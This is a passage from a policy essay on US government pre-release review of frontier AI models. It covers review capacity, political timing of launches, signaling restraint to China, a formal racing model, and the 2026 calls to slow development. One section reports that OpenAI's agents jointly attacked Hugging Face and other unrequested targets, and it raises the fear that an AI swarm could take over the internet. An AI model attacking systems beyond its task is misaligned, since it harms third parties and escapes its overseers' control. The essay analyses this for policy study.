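Astra came out only 56 days after GPT-5.6's general release. At that pace, a developer that reviewed every flagship model for 90 days would often have two under review at once. Ninety days therefore seems very long for this industry, even if the developer keeps working during the review. Thirty days is easier to fit between launches, and Anthropic's decision to wait six weeks suggests that a leading company can tolerate a delay of that length when it thinks the reason is good enough.

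### Several models and one small testing office

Opponents of the draft order had pointed out that six models arrived in one three-month period, and the summer of 2026 was just as busy. Between July and September, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model, and Meta and SpaceXAI updated their own models. Not all six would necessarily count as covered frontier models, but three came out in a single week in July, which makes queues harder to avoid than the quarterly total suggests.

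If one team needs ten days for each review, six models take up 60 days of a 90-day quarter. If the models arrive 15 days apart, none has to wait. If three arrive on the same day, the last review finishes 30 days later. Two teams would cut that to 20 days, and three teams would cut it to ten. But three teams would have 270 working days between them and only 60 days of work, so they would be idle more than three-quarters of the time.

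CAISI could borrow specialists from other agencies during busy weeks, or share the work with the British institute if the institute gets the models. CAISI needs the help, and ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want quick reviews, but more examiners would also help safety.

A queue also gives developers a reason to submit models early, before the safeguards are ready, to hold a place. In August, officials asked companies for models as close to release as possible. If developers send unfinished ones, examiners may have to test them twice, which would make the queue longer.

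### What counts as a new model

Developers improve their models constantly, and a product's name is a poor guide to how much has changed. Under OpenAI's naming system, the number marks a generation, but Sol and the two smaller tiers can each improve at their own pace, so Sol could become much better without a new number. By contrast, *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a LessWrong post, called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a relatively minor development despite its number, because Anthropic presented it as a cheaper and faster version of Opus 4.8.

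The June order uses a capability threshold, which is better than relying on names. But once a model is above the threshold, its later versions probably will be too, and a threshold alone can't distinguish a major upgrade from a small fix. If every version had to wait 30 days, review would delay safety fixes.

Officials could instead review only versions that improve by some minimum amount, such as ten points on the government's tests. They would need to measure the improvement from the last version they reviewed, because otherwise a developer could make four updates of eight points each and gain 32 points without a review. Even this rule would miss some changes, because new tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous. GPT-5.6 came with an "ultra" mode that divides a job among several agents, and a developer could add something similar to an older model without retraining it.

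Because the administration's framework is secret, a developer planning a small update has little public guidance on whether to expect a wait.

### Launches timed for political reasons

Officials who can influence a launch date could do so for reasons unrelated to safety. They might delay a model until after an election, or rush one out in response to a Chinese release or to give the president something to announce at a summit. Nobody appears to have documented a case of American officials doing any of these things.

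*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes two hypothetical scenarios. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor launch, perhaps one his family had invested in. The think tank opposes the administration politically, but the examples would be just as worrying under a Democratic president.

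Some release dates can already look suspicious. Lutnick interviewed Altman at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on September 2, and OpenAI launched Astra the next day. There is no evidence that the meeting affected the launch, and such coincidences are common. If a year has 12 important summits, votes and rival launches, and the seven-day windows around them don't overlap, the windows cover 84 days, or 23% of the year. With six launches on random dates, the chance that at least one falls in a window is 1 − 0.77⁶, or about 79%.

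Better evidence would be a message in which an official asked for a particular release date for political reasons, or a pattern of faster reviews for favored companies. Outsiders can't look for such a pattern unless the government publishes each review's start and end dates.

Officials also have good reasons to consider elections when deciding whether to delay a model's release. If a model can break into government networks, waiting until after an election might protect the computers that count the votes. But a president could give the same reason for delaying a model that might embarrass the governing party. A simple ban on considering political events is therefore unworkable, and it is safer to limit how long officials can delay a launch, whatever their reason.

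### Fixed deadlines with release by default

Under a fixed deadline with release by default, the developer may launch when the time runs out unless officials have formally objected, so a slow agency loses its chance to object. The June order already works this way on paper, because it limits the review to at most 30 days and gives nobody the power to block a release. But the GPT-5.6 preview had no published end date, and OpenAI could tell customers only that it hoped for wider availability "in the coming weeks".

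The rule would need a clear starting point, since officials could otherwise delay the deadline by calling a submission incomplete. A public list of what developers must provide would help. In June, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, even the administration did not seem to know what standards a company had to meet. Officials might also need one extension for a serious danger, provided they give a technical reason in writing. Taking submissions in order of arrival would keep officials from moving a favored company ahead of others.

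Release by default is risky when examiners are overworked. If three models arrive together and one team has 30 days for all of them, each gets an average of ten days of testing, and a dangerous one may be released because nobody had time to test it properly. A deadline therefore works well only with enough staff. It also doesn't stop officials from rushing a review so that an American model can launch before a Chinese one. Requiring them to finish a published minimum set of tests would protect better against that.

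A deadline in the voluntary framework would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the Commerce Department acted under export law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model under any law, and perhaps to give itself the power to override the restriction. These checks would be most useful against a long ban. Few lawsuits could finish within 13 days, so an automatic time limit would better protect a developer facing a short delay.

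## What review and restraint signal to rivals

Rival governments can see when an American company holds a model back, but they have to guess why. Chinese officials may be more willing to give up some speed for safety if they conclude that the United States will do so, but they could hurry if they think Washington is keeping the best tools for its own intelligence agencies. Review can affect the rivalry between the countries even when examiners find nothing wrong with a model.

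### How actions reveal intentions

A government that intends to race can promise restraint as easily as one that means it, so a promise alone is weak evidence of its intentions. A costly signal is better evidence because a government with different intentions would lose too much by sending it.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they commit publicly and would suffer at home for backing down. They sink costs when they spend money in advance, for example on mobilizing troops, and can't recover it whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then giving way when an opponent challenges them.

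Even a country that is sincere about restraint gives up time or money to show it, while a threat that works may require very little sacrifice, because the opponent gives in before anyone has to carry it out.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from the Georgetown research center CSET, applies Fearon's ideas to AI and adds two kinds of cost, installment and reducible. A public commitment to test models ties a government's hands, while licensing requirements and testing facilities are sunk costs. Installment costs, such as continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centers, fall due later. A government pays reducible costs up front but can recover some of them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

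Tying hands works only if someone at home would punish a broken promise. American voters might. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press and NORC poll from autumn 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A president who published a review schedule and then ignored it could therefore lose votes. Chinese leaders don't face such voters, so they may need sunk costs or inspections to make a promise believable.

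### What a withheld model could mean

A country's actions can signal capability, meaning what it can do; restraint, meaning what it is willing to give up; or resolve, meaning that it will keep competing even if that requires great sacrifice. Beijing could have read Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April 2026 as any of the three. The company announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, which is evidence of capability. It passed up sales to the public, which looks like restraint. But it also gave the model to selected organizations, at first only American ones, and its engineers reportedly helped the NSA use it against adversaries. To a Chinese analyst, that could easily look like resolve to exploit an advantage.

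The analyst could check whether the company has also slowed work on its next model, which would suggest restraint, or whether its own researchers are still using Mythos at full speed, which would suggest that it wants to exploit an advantage. Outsiders can rarely see which is happening. More than one interpretation can also be true, because a developer can be cautious about public release and still want to help its own government.

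This guesswork is harder with AI than with most weapons. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, notes that the same general-purpose model can easily be adapted to civilian or military work, so its existence reveals little about how a state intends to use it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging a signal by how hard it would be to send without doing what it is supposed to show. By that test, withholding a model from the public is a poor signal of restraint, since a company can stop selling a model and keep using it in the AI race.

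### When review is credible evidence of restraint

Suppose a rival can't tell whether a state is restrained, and so willing to trade speed for safety, or racing. Let *b* be what the state gains if the rival believes it is restrained, perhaps because the rival then slows down too. Let *r* be what a restrained state loses from review, minus the value it places on the flaws examiners find, and let *g* be the same net loss for a racing state. Normally *g* is larger than *r*, because a racing state cares more about lost time and less about the flaws.

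A restrained state gains *b* − *r* from review, so it chooses review if *b* is greater than *r*. A racing state gains *b* − *g*, so it declines if *b* is less than *g*. Only the restrained state chooses review when

*r* < *b* < *g*.

In that case, a rival that sees a review can infer restraint. If *b* exceeds both costs, both kinds of state choose review and the rival learns nothing from it.

For example, suppose that a restrained state loses 1 unit for each day of review, a racing state loses 3, and either state gains 60 if it is believed.

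| Length of review | Cost to a restrained state | Cost to a racing state | Who would accept it in order to be believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 13 | 39 | Both |
| 30 days | 30 | 90 | Only the restrained state |
| 90 days | 90 | 270 | Neither |

With these numbers, any review of between 20 and 60 days separates the two kinds of state. The example illustrates why a very short review would persuade nobody, but the numbers are invented, so 30 days may not be the right length in practice. The example also illustrates why trust gets harder to earn as it becomes more valuable. If being believed were worth 100, perhaps because the rival would stop work altogether, even a racing state would accept a 30-day review to be believed.

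The best answer that supporters of review have to the race argument is that a review can delay a release without delaying development. But that makes review a weaker signal of restraint, because a racing state mainly wants to build the next model and would lose little by waiting to sell a finished one. If a restrained state lost 0.4 units a day from such a review and a racing state lost 0.5, the review would have to last between 120 and 150 days to distinguish the two. If a later release also kept rivals from copying the model, a racing state might choose to wait anyway, and then no length of review would reveal its intentions. To reassure a rival, a government has to give up something that a racing government would badly want to keep, such as time spent training new models.

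### Why a voluntary and secret scheme signals little

The goals of Trump's June order are cyber defense and American leadership, so it can succeed even if Beijing ignores it. But it is a very weak signal of restraint.

Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer's decision to take part is better evidence about the developer than about the government. CSET warns that companies' motives may differ from those of the state where they are based. A racing company could also submit only the models it doesn't mind delaying. If it submitted one model in five for a 30-day review, its average loss from delay in the example would fall from 90 units per model to 18, well below the 60 it gains from being believed.

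Because the framework is secret, a rival may not know that a review took place, or what it involved. If the rival can confirm the review with probability *q*, the expected gain from review falls from *b* to *qb*, and the condition becomes *r* < *qb* < *g*. In the 30-day example, *q* would have to be more than one half. If *q* were one in ten, the expected gain would be only 6 units, and even a restrained state would not accept a loss of 30 units to reassure its rival.

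A president could also revoke the order with a signature, so a government trying to get ahead could announce reviews, wait for its rival to slow down, and then cancel them.

The government could address some of this by publishing a list of the models it had reviewed, the dates of each review and the kinds of tests involved. That would raise *q*, and it would constrain officials a little, because Congress and the press could see when they skipped a review. A statute would constrain them more than an order would.

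Outside verification would add evidence from someone with less reason to mislead the rival. But Chinese officials might distrust an American auditor, and a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory would be an obvious espionage risk. CSET acknowledges this tension between transparency and security. Counting chips in data centers may be a reasonable compromise, since it could show how much computing a country is using for AI without revealing how its models work.

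### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Publishing what AI systems can do has another possible drawback, which appears in a mathematical model of a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

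The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team also adds a risk of ε to the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

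*s* = μ/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. More enmity or more teams therefore mean less safety.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team has to worry only about the runner-up. If its lead in capability is Δ, it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where *e* is enmity. If it chose more safety, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake it. So when enmity is 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 or more takes every precaution.

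Armstrong and his coauthors also work out the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

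Ignorance is safest in every row. In the first two rows, learning about the other team raises the danger further, because teams that discover the race is close take fewer precautions. But in the third row, where cutting corners matters a lot and enmity is moderate, sharing information is safer than keeping it private.

Both sides of the debate over review can use these results. A leader with a large, known lead can be careful with less risk of being overtaken, which is a good reason to want a lead. But a leader with a narrow lead has the strongest reason to cut corners, and published estimates that put Chinese models only months behind could encourage this.

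The model leaves out most of what governments do. The race happens once, and the teams can't negotiate, inspect each other or learn from small accidents. There is no regulator, and precautions only slow a team down. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* raised these last two points, and one argued that teams would need at least some safety for their AI to work in the real world. The model also leaves out copying, which can let a runner-up gain from the leader's work. Armstrong and colleagues mention other possible refinements, such as uncertain capabilities and different levels of enmity, and warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

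The dangerous information in the model concerns capability, and nothing in the results implies that a country should hide how carefully it tests. A government could publish the dates and types of its reviews and let outsiders confirm them, but keep the scores secret. This would be difficult because developers advertise their scores to win customers.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the dangers of AI and went public with his fears. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.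 Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

His plan had three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first alone. The company committed to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the same access as employees. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need government support. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

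Amodei did not make a slowdown by American companies depend on China's consent, but he wrote that its length should be "limited by the lead" they hold, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). To preserve that lead, he wanted to deny China AI chips and chipmaking equipment and crack down on distillation.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put the American lead at well under a year. His proposal therefore needs either chip controls that lengthen the lead considerably or the Chinese agreement that he considered hardest to get.

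Other executives were less specific. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and scaled back OpenAI's development work, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). His statement concerns American competitors and sets no condition about China. Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, and Garekar reports support from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Such public agreement commits an executive to little, because it doesn't specify how much to slow down or for how long. Coxon went further and urged the United States and China to slow down together.

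Trump answered on September 13, during a trip to Ireland. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins," as ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported. He accepted the possibility of guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". A day later, he called them "a hoax" in a live telephone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump did not offer to slow down if China did. His reply signaled resolve to Beijing and gave Chinese leaders little reason to expect that he would reciprocate any restraint.

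Sacks replied that executives who feared superintelligence could simply agree not to build it, ABC13 Houston reported. He was hostile to the campaign, but he had a point, because a company that slows down at its own expense gives better evidence of its sincerity than one that asks everybody to slow down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was suspicious for a similar reason, although he favors regulation. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might do the leading company little harm, since its competitors would have less chance to overtake it. Amodei may still be sincere, but this makes his proposal weaker evidence of restraint than the same proposal from a company in third place.

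In November, Anthropic took some steps alone, including an experiment with a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much such measures would slow progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown. He expected the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of fastest progress, to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He expected a six-week delay to a model's initial training, with other research continuing, to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows a company down, and so to how much a rival should infer from it. Even a company that was racing could easily accept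 the six-week delay if it lost only two or three days.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump received Xi at the White House on September 24, their second summit of the year. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent had focused on the channel in talks before the summit. The regular talks are called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI.

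Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. But neither side agreed to slow down or to let the other inspect anything. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

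A state that is racing can join a dialogue about as easily as one that is showing restraint, so the agreement is weak evidence of either government's intentions. The channel could still help avoid misunderstandings. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, officials could explain the accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for similar reasons after the Cuban Missile Crisis, while their arms race continued. Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI talks might matter more than the summit's trade agreements. That is plausible in the long run, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

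The leaders' November agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions went slightly further, though neither leader offered to delay a model. The agreement was a public commitment on a specific subject, so breaking it would do them some harm. But a rival would find it very hard to check, since nobody outside an army can easily see whether a person or a program chose a target.

### Whether one-sided restraint invites exploitation

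Some critics of the September proposals thought China would use the time to get ahead. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatened both. He pointed out that people had downloaded the Chinese open model Qwen three billion times in six months. This is good evidence that China was already ahead in open models, so the slowdown plan did not cause that lead. A rule that applied only to the most capable closed models would do little to widen it.

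Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. He thinks an agreement with China is probably unavoidable, because making superintelligence safe will take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

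Amodei rejected a pause in his second essay, published on November 30. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and said authoritarian states must not build AI first. He and Lifland disagree about China and also about how long the safety work will take. Longer leads and domestic rules might be enough if that work takes only a year, but no plausible American lead would be long enough if it takes ten.

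The choice can be put as a simple gamble. Suppose the United States slows down first, and that there is a chance *p* that China follows. If China follows, the United States gains *V*, and if China exploits the slowdown, the United States loses *L*. Slowing down pays on average when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*p* > *L*/(*V* + *L*).

If *V* is 60 and *L* is 30, there has to be at least a one-in-three chance that China will follow. A short pause that the United States could end at any time might reduce *L* to 5, and then a chance of about 8% would be enough. This makes it attractive to start with small steps. But a pause that gives up almost nothing is poor evidence of restraint, so it probably makes China less likely to follow.

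What a country does alongside its restraint also affects *p*. Shultz accused Amodei of inflaming tensions with China, the country whose help the United States most needs on AI safety, and of implying without evidence that Chinese people don't care about losing control of AI. This is a problem even for someone who supports chip controls because, as CSET observes, signals sent together can contradict one another. A Chinese official who hears an American company propose both a slowdown and tighter controls on China's chips could reasonably conclude that the aim is to make the American lead permanent.

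Continuing to race also sends a signal. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to building AI as capable as humans. Both this warning and the assumption that a rival will accept falling further behind are speculative.

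There is little direct evidence about how China would respond. Altman and other American executives supported Amodei within days, but they operate under the same laws and can check on each other more easily than two rival governments can. Xi's statements about human control are encouraging, but he gave up nothing by making them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both also value AI for global competition.

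The disagreement matters most for a long pause in development. A 30-day review that lets developers keep working gives China very little to exploit, but is too small a sacrifice to persuade Beijing to negotiate.
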